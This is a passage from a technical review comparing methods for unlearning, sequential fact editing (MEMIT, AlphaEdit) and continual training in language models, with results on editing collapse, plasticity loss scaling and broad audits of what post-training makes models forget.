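Σ (weighted retain share − forget share)² + γ × Σ (token weight − 1)²

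The first sum runs over the selected experts and the second over the retained tokens. No weight may fall below 1, and the setting γ keeps the weights from growing too large. TRACE solves this problem again for every batch, which added about 5% to training time in one test.

The table gives average accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer-security questions, followed by accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP / MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP / MMLU |
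|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% / 59.5% | 49.0% / 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% / 23.0% | 31.3% / 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% / 49.2% | 28.3% / 45.5% |
| ESFT | 28.3% / 53.2% | 24.9% / 51.0% |
| TRACE, expert selection only | 26.6% / 57.3% | 24.9% / 53.4% |
| TRACE, with reweighting | 27.1% / 58.2% | 26.4% / 55.4% |

Selecting experts produced nearly all the benefit. On Qwen1.5-MoE, it raised MMLU accuracy by 34 points, while reweighting added less than one point. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reweighting added two points, but WMDP accuracy also rose by 1.4 points, so part of the gain may come from weaker unlearning.

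Reweighting helped more when Xie and colleagues made Qwen3-30B-A3B unlearn the Harry Potter novels. The score on knowledge the model was meant to keep was 55.2 with selection alone and 66.0 with reweighting added. The original model scored 62.5, so the trained model must have learned new facts from the retained text. TRACE also used two passes through the data, compared with one for the competing methods.

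The reweighting increases the total strength of the retain loss, because weights can rise above 1 but never fall below it. The ablation compares the reweighting with equal weights at the same λ, but equal weights at a higher λ would be a better baseline for showing how much the choice of tokens matters.

Choosing a better retain set may work as well as reweighting. TRACE used general Wikipedia text as its retain set. Plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE on both models when its retain set was harmless biology and computer-security text. The models route this text more like the hazardous text, so training on it reaches the experts that need protection without any reweighting. However, this text takes more work to collect.

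### One expert against many

Zhuang and colleagues claim that unlearning works best in a single expert, but Xie and colleagues argue that one expert has too little capacity when the forget set uses many experts, so SEUF has to change that expert heavily to remove enough knowledge. In their tests, both versions of TRACE kept more MMLU accuracy than SEUF on both models. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they also removed more of the hazardous knowledge.

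The SEUF scores may understate what the method can do. Xie and colleagues ran it with a learning rate of 0.0002, which they describe as its original setting, but Zhuang and colleagues report using 0.0001. In the original tests, SEUF with gradient difference left Qwen1.5-MoE with an MMLU accuracy of 53.0%, still below TRACE's 58.2%, though the later tests also removed biology knowledge, which makes the task harder.

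The evidence against training several experts also has a weakness. Zhuang and colleagues found that utility fell as they trained more experts, but they used gradient ascent, which has no retain loss. Each additional expert was therefore trained to lose knowledge, with nothing to protect its other abilities. TRACE trains many experts but protects them with retained text.

*GRIP* tests the question more directly by varying the constraint and the number of experts separately. These runs again used RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy rises when a test forces the unlearned model to use the experts the original router would have picked for a hazardous question.

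| Router constraint | Experts trained | WMDP | MMLU | Routing stability | Knowledge recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | One | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 8 |
| Penalty | All | 26% | 47% | 0.88 | 7 |
| Projection | One | 27% | 60% | 0.96 | 7 |
| Projection | All | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 3 |

Training all the experts lowered MMLU accuracy by 11 points when routing changes were only penalized, in line with what Zhuang and colleagues found, but raised it by five points with projection. The best number of experts to train may therefore depend on how well the method preserves routing. When many experts change at once, the activations drift more, and a soft penalty may not be enough to keep ordinary text on its original routes.

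The recovery test is also evidence for changing many experts. Restoring the original routes raised accuracy by 11 points after unconstrained unlearning, but by only 3 after all experts were trained with projection. Changing one expert apparently leaves some hazardous knowledge in other experts that the original router would have used. The researchers ran this test only on the version of GRIP that constrains training. The repaired version might leave more knowledge behind, because its experts went through unlearning while the routes were still shifting.

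The table is an imperfect test of SEUF. GRIP describes SEUF's penalty as acting on the router's weights, but the anchor loss that Zhuang and colleagues define acts on the router's outputs. Each cell also appears to come from a single run, and the researchers warn that differences below about two points mean little in a related set of single runs.

Other work suggests that knowledge is usually spread over many experts. *From Facts to Personas* (2026) tried to remove some of the characters that a dense model with added LoRA experts had learned to play. The researchers describe the experts as entangled. After unlearning with gradient difference, the experts' internal features for the characters that were meant to be kept had little similarity to the original features.

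Jin and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge into experts they could then delete. They added eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that the model used much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During training, hazardous text could update only the new experts, and ordinary text only the original ones. Deleting the new experts from one model, Intern-S2, lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9%. The knowledge was therefore partly concentrated in the new experts, but much of it remained elsewhere, which Jin and colleagues attribute partly to the original experts and partly to attention and shared experts.

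## Long sequences of edits and training tasks

Most of the experiments above changed a model once or taught it a few tasks. A developer who keeps correcting a model's facts or training it on new text may change it thousands of times. Small losses can then add up, and after enough training a network can become slower at learning anything new.

### Writing facts into a layer

Fact editing changes a model's answer to a particular question by calculating new weights directly instead of running ordinary training. The main methods treat a feed-forward module as a key-value store. The first part of the module turns a token's activations into a list of numbers, the key k. The module's last weight matrix, W, turns the key into an output, the value v = Wk. For the phrase "The latest Olympic Game was held in", the key represents the event and the relation, and the value represents Paris. To edit this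 fact, a program finds a value that would make the model name another city, then changes W so the same key produces that value.

MEMIT, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2023, edits many facts at once. Let K₁ hold the keys of the facts to change, V₁ their new values, and K₀ the keys of facts to keep. MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

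The first term measures how far the new facts are from their intended values. The second is a soft constraint on changes to the retained facts. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

Nobody can list every fact stored in a model, so editing methods usually estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. In a sequence of edits, MEMIT also adds KₚKₚᵀ inside the brackets, where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits.

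Suppose keys have only two numbers, nine retained samples have the key (1, 0), and one has the key (0, 1). An edit must raise the output on (1, 1) by 1. MEMIT's update is about (0.05, 0.47). It mostly changes the second direction, which only one retained sample uses, but it makes only 53% of the intended change.

### Collapse after 2,000 edits

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models withstand repeated editing by making 2,000 edits to each model, in 20 rounds of 100. One dataset, CounterFact, replaces true facts with false ones. It measures how often the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still gets facts about related subjects right. The other, ZsRE, consists of ordinary factual questions. The table includes ROME, an older method that edits one fact at a time, and AlphaEdit, the study's own method.

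| Model and method | CounterFact: new facts | CounterFact: related facts | ZsRE: new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, unedited | 7.9% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2% | 83.1% | 26.3% |
| MEMIT | 98.6% | 63.6% | 94.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 75.5% | 99.8% |

CounterFact compares two answers, so a model that picks between them at random scores 50%. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, the Llama model scored close to 50% on related facts. On ZsRE, ROME made the model worse at the questions it was being edited to answer than it had been before any editing.

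The edits also damaged general abilities. Fang and colleagues gave the edited Llama model six tests, including sentiment classification, grammar and MMLU. After 2,000 edits with the older methods, all six scores were falling rapidly towards zero, which a test after a single round would not have shown.

How many edits a model can withstand depends on the model as well as the method. GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, learned nearly all the new facts when edited with MEMIT but lost about 20 points on related facts.

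### AlphaEdit's projection

AlphaEdit, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, replaces MEMIT's soft constraint on K₀ with null-space projection. With P as the projector for the retained keys, it minimises:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits. In principle, the projection leaves the layer's outputs on the retained keys unchanged, no matter how many edits follow. P doesn't depend on the new facts, so an editor computes it only once.

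After 3,000 edits, the Llama model's scores on the six general tests were about the same as before editing. When Fang and colleagues added the projection to MEMIT and two related methods, scores on general abilities improved by an average of 43%. But Llama's score on CounterFact's related facts fell by 22 points with AlphaEdit, so protecting a sample of Wikipedia facts doesn't protect every fact closely related to an edited one.

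The exact guarantee also fails in practice. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so the retained keys use every direction at least slightly and none is free. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the retained keys use it, is below 0.01. The squared shift in the retained outputs can then be as large as 0.01 times the squared size of the update.

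That limit grows as edits accumulate. After 100 rounds of equal-sized updates, the limit on the squared shift is 100 times as high as after one round if the updates are perpendicular to each other, and 10,000 times as high if they all point the same way. *BetaEdit* found that the disturbance to retained knowledge grew with the number of edits and was often larger than with MEMIT.

In the two-number example, a projection can do more damage than a soft constraint. Suppose the cut-off treats the second direction as free because only one retained sample uses it. Without the penalty on size, AlphaEdit's update would be (0, 1), which makes the full change and causes a squared shift of 1 across the retained samples. Lengthening MEMIT's update until it also makes the full change gives (0.1, 0.9), with a squared shift of 0.9. MEMIT does slightly better because it takes account of how much each direction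 is used, instead of sorting directions into occupied and free.

It is therefore less clear why models keep their general abilities for longer under AlphaEdit. *FisherEdit* (2026) asks whether the projection, the strength of the penalty on size or the cut-off is responsible. Other methods improve when only the projection is added to them, which favours the projection as the explanation. The penalty could also matter, since smaller updates do less damage to knowledge that the Wikipedia sample missed.

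### Beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the method with its released code. They closely matched the original scores for new and related facts after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. The table gives CounterFact scores for new facts, then for related facts.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 99.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 49.5% | 69.4% / 52.9% |
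| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5% / 66.5% | 48.2% / 46.7% | 47.5% / 44.9% |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% / 66.1% | 49.2% / 51.3% | 48.5% / 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% / 75.7% | 48.3% / 51.4% | 97.8% / 62.2% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to 50% on both measures, but GPT-J had almost fully recovered after 5,000 more. The results at 5,000 edits therefore look suspicious, because a model that had lost its knowledge would be unlikely to regain it through further edits. Suresh and Hariharan say that GPT-J's recovery may be an artifact of the evaluation.

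Their tests of general ability are better evidence of gradual damage, because these were repeated after every 1,000 edits. Llama3-8B's scores were stable at first, but several declined steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000 edits. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. GPT-J and GPT2-XL lost less, but they started with lower scores on several of the tests.

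*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also made 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama3 and found a similar decline. It tracked the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix, which changed little in the early rounds but rotated further as edits accumulated, until their similarity to the original directions was below 0.3. General test scores collapsed over the same period. This suggests that damage to these directions contributes to the collapse, but the growing size of the total change to the weights could also explain both trends.

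Writing ability may decline much earlier. Fang and colleagues reported fluent text after 2,000 edits, but when Suresh and Hariharan tried to reproduce the result, the edited models wrote incoherently, although they scored almost perfectly on the new facts. Part of the problem was a fault in the released code that generates text. Replacing that code brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or another software fault caused this.

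### Free directions and poor samples

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit fails after thousands of edits because it runs out of free directions. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits only with a penalty, so it wouldn't stop working abruptly when those directions ran out. *EvoEdit* (2025) notes that this penalty grows with the number of edits and makes it harder to write new facts. If nine earlier edits and a new one have the same key after projection, and we ignore the penalty on the update's size, the best compromise makes only a tenth of the new change and shifts each earlier fact by the same amount. EvoEdit instead updates the projection after each edit to exclude the keys of earlier edits as well. This protects those edits more firmly but also uses up free directions.

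The saturation explanation is unproven, because Suresh and Hariharan didn't measure how many directions were left. Other results suggest that the choice of retained keys and the cut-off can matter more than the number of edits. *Moir* (2026) tuned AlphaEdit's cut-off separately for each model and made as many as 5,000 edits in sequence, or 20,000 in a single batch. General abilities in Llama3 and OLMo2 stayed stable throughout.

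In Qwen3, however, scores on mathematics (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval) fell to nearly zero when the retained keys came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both scores stayed near their original levels with keys from *Moir*'s method. A combined measure of retained abilities was about 0.2 with the WikiText keys and 0.6 with *Moir*'s, and there was a gap at every number of edits tested. The failure on Qwen3 therefore came from protecting the wrong knowledge rather than using up free directions.

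AlphaEdit fails on some models. Suresh and Hariharan found that it taught Gemma-2 few of the new facts and lowered the model's ZsRE score from 10.9% to 0.4%. They attribute this to a normalisation step after the feed-forward module, which rescales the edited output in a way AlphaEdit's calculation doesn't account for. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but the unedited model had already scored close to chance on CounterFact, so that result is weaker evidence about editing.

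### Where sequential training does its damage

Ordinary fine-tuning on a series of tasks can also make a model lose more of its earlier abilities with each task. A lower score on an old task doesn't show where in the network the loss occurred. The final layer, or output head, turns internal activations into probabilities for each answer. If training on new tasks makes the head favour answers from those tasks, the model can fail an old task even though the rest of the network still represents it well.

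Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, tested this by training language models on sequences of classification tasks, such as sorting news articles or customer requests. Before testing a model on each task, they retrained its output head and kept the rest of the model frozen. Models trained on all the tasks together scored an average of 96.4% across three models and five groups of tasks.

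| Sequential training method | Final accuracy | With retrained head | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% |

The last three methods use replay or distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Nearly all of their apparent loss came from a mismatch between the head and the rest of the network. Plain fine-tuning also damaged the internal representations, which left a gap of about 44 points on one set of relation-classification tasks and almost none on another.

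A network may score high with a retrained head even if it has forgotten its training, because general features from pretraining can be enough for the new head to do the task. On one set of relation-classification tasks, a small model trained with L2KD scored only 4.9 points higher with a retrained head just after learning a task than just before. But across all the tasks, the average difference was over 70 points for each method, so in most cases the rest of the network had learned something the new head could use.

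Retraining the head separately for each task uses labelled data that a deployed system might not have. In a more practical test on Llama-3.2-1B, Kim and colleagues retrained the head once after each stage, with about one stored example per class. This raised final accuracy by 23.8 points on average.

Comparing the internal representations also showed that LoRA preserved old representations better than full fine-tuning but built weaker new ones, a trade-off not visible in the final scores. On a set of banking requests, both methods lost more than 82 points on old tasks when tested through the ordinary head. A measure of how well the internal activations separated the answers fell by 1.9 points with LoRA and 3.7 with full fine-tuning. Learning a new task improved that measure by 2.7 points with LoRA and 6.1 with full fine-tuning.

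### Networks that stop learning

A network can become worse at learning even without a constraint on its weights. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this with long sequences of changing tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Nature, 2024). In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) recount that in experiments based on handwritten digits, the decline usually appeared after long training and began earlier in smaller networks. Dohare and colleagues also proposed a remedy called continual backpropagation, which periodically gives nearly inactive units new starting weights.

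A group including Hernandez-Garcia, who also worked on the Nature study, looked for the same decline in language models. They trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the weights that represent individual tokens. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian. Some runs repeated this cycle up to 48 times, with fresh text each time.

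After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. They measured how fast it learned by the area under its loss curve, with a smaller area meaning faster learning. They also reset the optimizer before each language to rule out its leftover settings as the cause of any decline.

Training on other languages usually helped at first. The area eventually fell by more than 1.5% in the largest model and by 0.5% in one with 53 million weights, but it later began to rise in every model. The two smallest models got worse after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights began to get worse only after the seventh.

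The beginning of this decline, or onset, followed a scaling law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token language blocks before onset. Doubling the number of weights multiplies T by only about 1.77. The models with 12 million and 53 million weights were some distance from the fitted line, but the formula predicted models left out of the fit better than the three others the researchers tried.

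The decline also occurred without abrupt changes of language. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models still eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The model with 27 million weights fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

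Both figures are more than 10,000 tokens per weight, compared with 140 in the longest runs of the weight-decay study described earlier. The decline was also gradual, and the model could still learn Vietnamese. The test can't entirely separate slower learning from a worse starting point, because both increase the area under the loss curve.

### What changes inside the network

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found several internal changes but no single cause of the declining ability to learn. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the feed-forward units in one layer became nearly inactive compared with the rest of that layer. In a model with 106 million weights, nearly 80% of the units in one layer did. But in the model with 12 million weights, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while the model's ability to learn kept falling.

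Weight size didn't explain the decline in learning any better. Average weight size usually rose during training, and larger weights can slow learning in networks with normalisation layers. But in the 106-million-weight model, average weight size fell steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while learning was getting worse. Some attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text and others concentrated on very few tokens, but these changes didn't reliably come before the decline.

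### Stronger weight decay

Keeping weights small during pretraining can help a model adapt, even if growing weights don't fully explain the decline. In the February 2026 study described earlier, Han and colleagues found that the best weight decay for later reasoning tasks was 1.0 in models trained on 20 tokens per weight and 0.3 in a model trained on 140. Both values are above the usual 0.1, but the best value may be lower still for longer training.

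Stronger decay made the base model worse. For the model trained on 140 tokens per weight, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss on unseen text from 2.609 to 2.621, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1.2% less probability on average. A decay of 1.0 raised the loss to 2.706, which means about 9% less probability. After fine-tuning, both models with stronger decay still did better than the one with the usual setting.

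Stronger decay also made the models fit their training text less closely. In models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the gap between loss on unseen text and loss on training text shrank steadily as decay increased. This suggests that the models retained less detail from their training text, which is a loss of stability. The result doesn't show whether they would forget more during later fine-tuning, because the main experiments measured only performance on the new tasks.

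The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the benefit. With stronger decay, simple classifiers could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the model's activations. A decay of 1.0 also roughly halved the effective rank of the query-key matrices in attention, which may make the model less likely to fit noise. None of these experiments trained a model on a long series of tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used a decay of 0.1 throughout, so it is unknown whether a higher value would delay the onset they measured.

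### Resetting part of the way with FIRE

A developer can also try to restore plasticity in a model that has already lost it. Starting again from random weights makes a network easy to train but destroys what it knows. FIRE, the method of partial reset mentioned earlier, replaces each weight matrix with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

new W = W (WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This keeps the input and output directions of the matrix's components but sets their strengths, called singular values, to 1. A matrix with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.1 would keep its three pairs of directions, but all three values would become 1. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the network, the FIRE study proves that such matrices limit the curvature of the loss and prevent some units from being much less active than others.

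Calculating the formula exactly is slow, so FIRE approximates it. It first shrinks the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces each strength s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and almost 1. Five steps are usually enough for good results and add less than 1% to training time, but they don't fully equalise the matrix. A strength of 0.01, for example, reaches only about 0.08.

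To test FIRE on language, Han and colleagues pretrained a model with about 100 million weights on WikiText, then trained it on a mixture of WikiText and a larger collection of web text. The longer the first stage lasted, the worse an unmodified model did in the second. Applying FIRE between the stages largely prevented this. Resetting the model completely worked worse than leaving it alone, because the loss of useful knowledge outweighed the gain in plasticity.

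FIRE also did well on image classification and reinforcement learning, though DASH, another method of resetting weights, beat it in one test of a small vision transformer. In all these experiments, the model kept training on old data as well as new, so the results show that a reset model can quickly return to good performance when it can relearn, but not how much it would retain without the old data. The language test had only two stages, and the later checkpoints came after the model's best point in the first stage, so part of what FIRE repaired may have been ordinary overfitting.

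### What to expect in much larger models

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used their scaling law to estimate that larger models would begin to lose plasticity after 1.8 trillion tokens if they had 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion if they had 7 billion. They compared these estimates with the results of Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models with 1 billion weights did worse after fine-tuning if pretraining had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at that length. The agreement is encouraging, but Springer and colleagues used ordinary pretraining data and a different test of learning.

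Extending the law further gives a predicted onset of about 60 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion weights, more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Larger models should be able to train on more tokens before the onset, but not in proportion to their size. The predicted onset falls from 1,800 tokens per weight at 1 billion weights to about 860 at 70 billion. A developer who increased model size and training data by the same factor would get closer to the onset each time. The law doesn't predict how severe the loss would be, and its estimates become less reliable as model size moves further from the tested range.

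There isn't even a tentative law for editing. Larger models have wider layers, which give an editor more directions to write in, but they also store more knowledge that uses those directions. Llama3-8B kept its BoolQ score until about 5,000 edits, while the 3-billion-weight Llama model collapsed after the first few thousand. That is only one comparison, and the *Moir* results show that an editor's choice of retained keys can ruin a model's mathematical ability at any number of edits.

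Size may also help a model keep old abilities more than it helps it learn new ones. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion weights on a sequence of tasks without replay. The larger models kept their old internal representations better, but didn't improve as consistently on new tasks. A very large model could therefore pass tests of its old abilities after many updates and still be learning less from each one, so a developer would need to measure both retention and new learning.

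## Broad audits of what was lost

Most of the studies described so far checked old abilities by comparing average scores on a few tests. An average can stay the same despite substantial losses if gains elsewhere offset them. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and after fine-tuning it gets 10 of those wrong and 10 others right. Its score is still 70%, but the new correct answers may not help someone who relied on the lost ones.

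### Counting individual answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after post-training in almost 30 cases, using 12 public benchmarks. They counted an answer as forgotten if it went from right to wrong and as gained if it went from wrong to right.

Guessing inflates both counts. If a model guesses at random on two-option questions before and after training, it will appear to forget 25% of the answers. Half of its first guesses are right, and it then gets half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the changes that chance would produce:

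forgotten = share that went from right to wrong − (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

Here a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. They subtract the same amount from the gains. With four options, the correction in the example above is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3 percentage points, so 7 of the 10 lost answers count as forgotten.

This correction may be too small. A model that gets 30 four-option questions wrong has probably guessed on about 40 and got 10 right by chance. If it guesses at random again on those 10 after training, it will miss 7 or 8 of them. The formula allows for only 3, because it assumes the model is no more likely to miss those questions than any others. But a model that repeats its old guesses will produce fewer chance changes.

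The table gives a selection of the corrected results, in percentage points.

| Starting model and training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on code | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on mathematics | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning examples (R1 Distill) | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, a small set of reasoning examples (LIMO) | 2.6 | 6.2 |
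| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics examples (OpenMath2) | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| A 32B reasoning model, reinforcement learning (INTELLECT-2) | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Instruction tuning changed Llama's average score by less than a point, although the model lost and gained more than 10 points' worth of correct answers. In mathematics, it gained 19.3 points and lost 7.3. In culture, it lost 25.3 and gained 3.9, but that category contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

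INTELLECT-2 is the closest to a control, since Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed the model. The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so about a point of apparent forgetting in a strong model may be noise. Weaker models guess more often and their scores are probably noisier, which could explain part of the study's finding that larger models usually forget less. For example, instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5-Coder models caused 13.0 points of forgetting at 3 billion weights and 8.4 at 32 billion.

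Some of the largest losses came partly from how the models formatted their answers. Two Qwen2.5 models trained on code-reasoning examples appeared to forget 14.9 and 17.7 points. But when the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, these models would give the number instead of its letter, and they often put answers inside Python code, where the scoring program could miss them. Models with extra pretraining on code also seemed to forget far more when tested with a chat prompt than when first shown a few examples of the required format.

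Harmon and colleagues conclude that widely used post-training methods cause less forgetting than the earlier literature suggests. But mixing the original weights back in, which the square law for interpolation supports, didn't reliably help. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, adding even a small share of the original weights made the trained model worse. The researchers suggest that the two sets of weights may have been too far apart for the square law, which holds only for small changes.

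### Abilities that knowledge tests miss

All 12 of those benchmarks use multiple-choice questions. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, used 28 benchmarks to track a wider range of abilities, in three groups:

- what a model can do when prompted well, such as recalling facts, reasoning and working in other languages
- what it does by default, such as refusing requests, covering the relevant points and choosing the length and layout of an answer
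- how reliably it carries out instructions, including output formats, tool use, long conversations and citations

Seven models with 4 to 80 billion weights were trained on mixtures of general data and either legal or medical data. The two training methods were supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one and uses a frozen copy of the original model as a reference.

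After training on legal data, the 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on the instruction-following test IFEval. Its multilingual score fell by 16.4%, which neither test would have revealed. The next table shows average changes in each model family after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, relative to the original scores.

| Ability or habit | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
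|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Knowledge and skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, much less than the length and formatting of their answers did. Llama's scores fell by 29.4% on multilingual tests and 16.6% on tests of consistency over several turns of conversation. Unlike Harmon and colleagues, Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between model size and forgetting.

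DPO usually did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, though it lowered multilingual scores by about 9% and made Llama 7.1% less likely to refuse unsafe requests. In a controlled test with the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size for both methods, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning.

Less learning can't generally explain why DPO caused smaller losses than supervised fine-tuning after legal training. Although equal training conditions don't guarantee equal learning, DPO improved scores on a legal benchmark more than supervised fine-tuning did for five of the seven models in the main experiments. The medical evidence is weaker because supervised fine-tuning did better for all seven models on a test of causal claims in research papers.

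The DPO result also complicates the case for training on a model's own current answers, since DPO used a fixed set. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, SimPO also used a fixed set, but it forgot roughly as much as supervised training. The difference may arise because SimPO, unlike DPO, has no frozen reference model.

Some of these changes may not be losses. A lawyer may prefer shorter answers with fewer bullet points. Supervised fine-tuning also made Gemma 54.9% less willing to attempt tasks with missing information, and declining such a task is sometimes right. Thede and colleagues count harmful drift in behaviour as forgetting, but acknowledge that whether a change is harmful depends on the use. They also note that padding could produce a recovery like Llama's, whose coverage of relevant points rose from 14.1% below its original level to 4.8% above it when DPO followed supervised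 fine-tuning.

Relative changes can also mislead. A fall from 10% to 8% counts as a 20% loss, but a fall from 90% to 88% counts as about 2%, so models with high starting scores look more stable. The use of a language model as the judge for 14 of the 52 measures may also introduce error. Thede and colleagues compared ten judge models and found that the measured changes had an average standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore can't explain the largest losses, but it could account for some of those near 1%, where the study's "minor" category begins.

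### Rank, learning rate and data

Thede and colleagues also looked for settings that would reduce the damage from supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the legal data with LoRA at ranks 8, 16 and 32, using learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001. At every rank, a higher learning rate improved legal performance and increased losses elsewhere. Raising the rank at a fixed learning rate had the same two effects.

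These results fit the objection that LoRA forgets less because it learns less. But the researchers plot learning and forgetting separately against the learning rate, so it is hard to tell whether, at the same legal score, a low rank with a high learning rate would forget less than a high rank with a low one. The sweep also covers mostly low rates for LoRA, since its best rate is usually about ten times that of full fine-tuning, which would be at the top of the range. Many of the runs may have forgotten little because they had barely learned the task.

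Changing the data didn't reliably help either. Replacing the legal mixture with general instruction data protected some abilities and harmed others, as did removing the general half of the original mixture. Replay did help in the experiments by Marek and colleagues, but their best results came from a KL penalty on the kind of text the model already knew. Here the models learned to imitate general answers from other sources, which is closer to learning another new task.

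### Knowledge holes after unlearning

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues looked for harmless questions that a model could answer well before unlearning but not afterwards. They counted such a question as a knowledge hole only if its answer wasn't in the forget set.

The researchers generated these questions in two ways. For "adjacent" questions, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. If a text explained which substances to mix to make a bomb, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For "latent" questions, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to find the unlearned model's failures. The separate model earned the highest reward when it wrote a valid question that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and it earned a bonus for variety. The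 researchers kept the questions that earned the highest reward, then removed near-duplicates and any that overlapped with the forget set.

The audit covered four methods. Three removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Of these, LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on retained data and on random, irrelevant answers, GAKL combines gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and the third combines NPO with ordinary training on retained data. The fourth method, RMU, removed knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer.

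| Method | Adjacent questions: answers scored 1 | Latent questions: answers scored 1 | MMLU before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% / 51.2% |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% / 51.6% |
| NPO | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% / 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% / 57.4% |

The original models never scored 1 on the adjacent questions and did so on at most 1% of the latent ones. After GAKL, a model asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible kept repeating the word "here".

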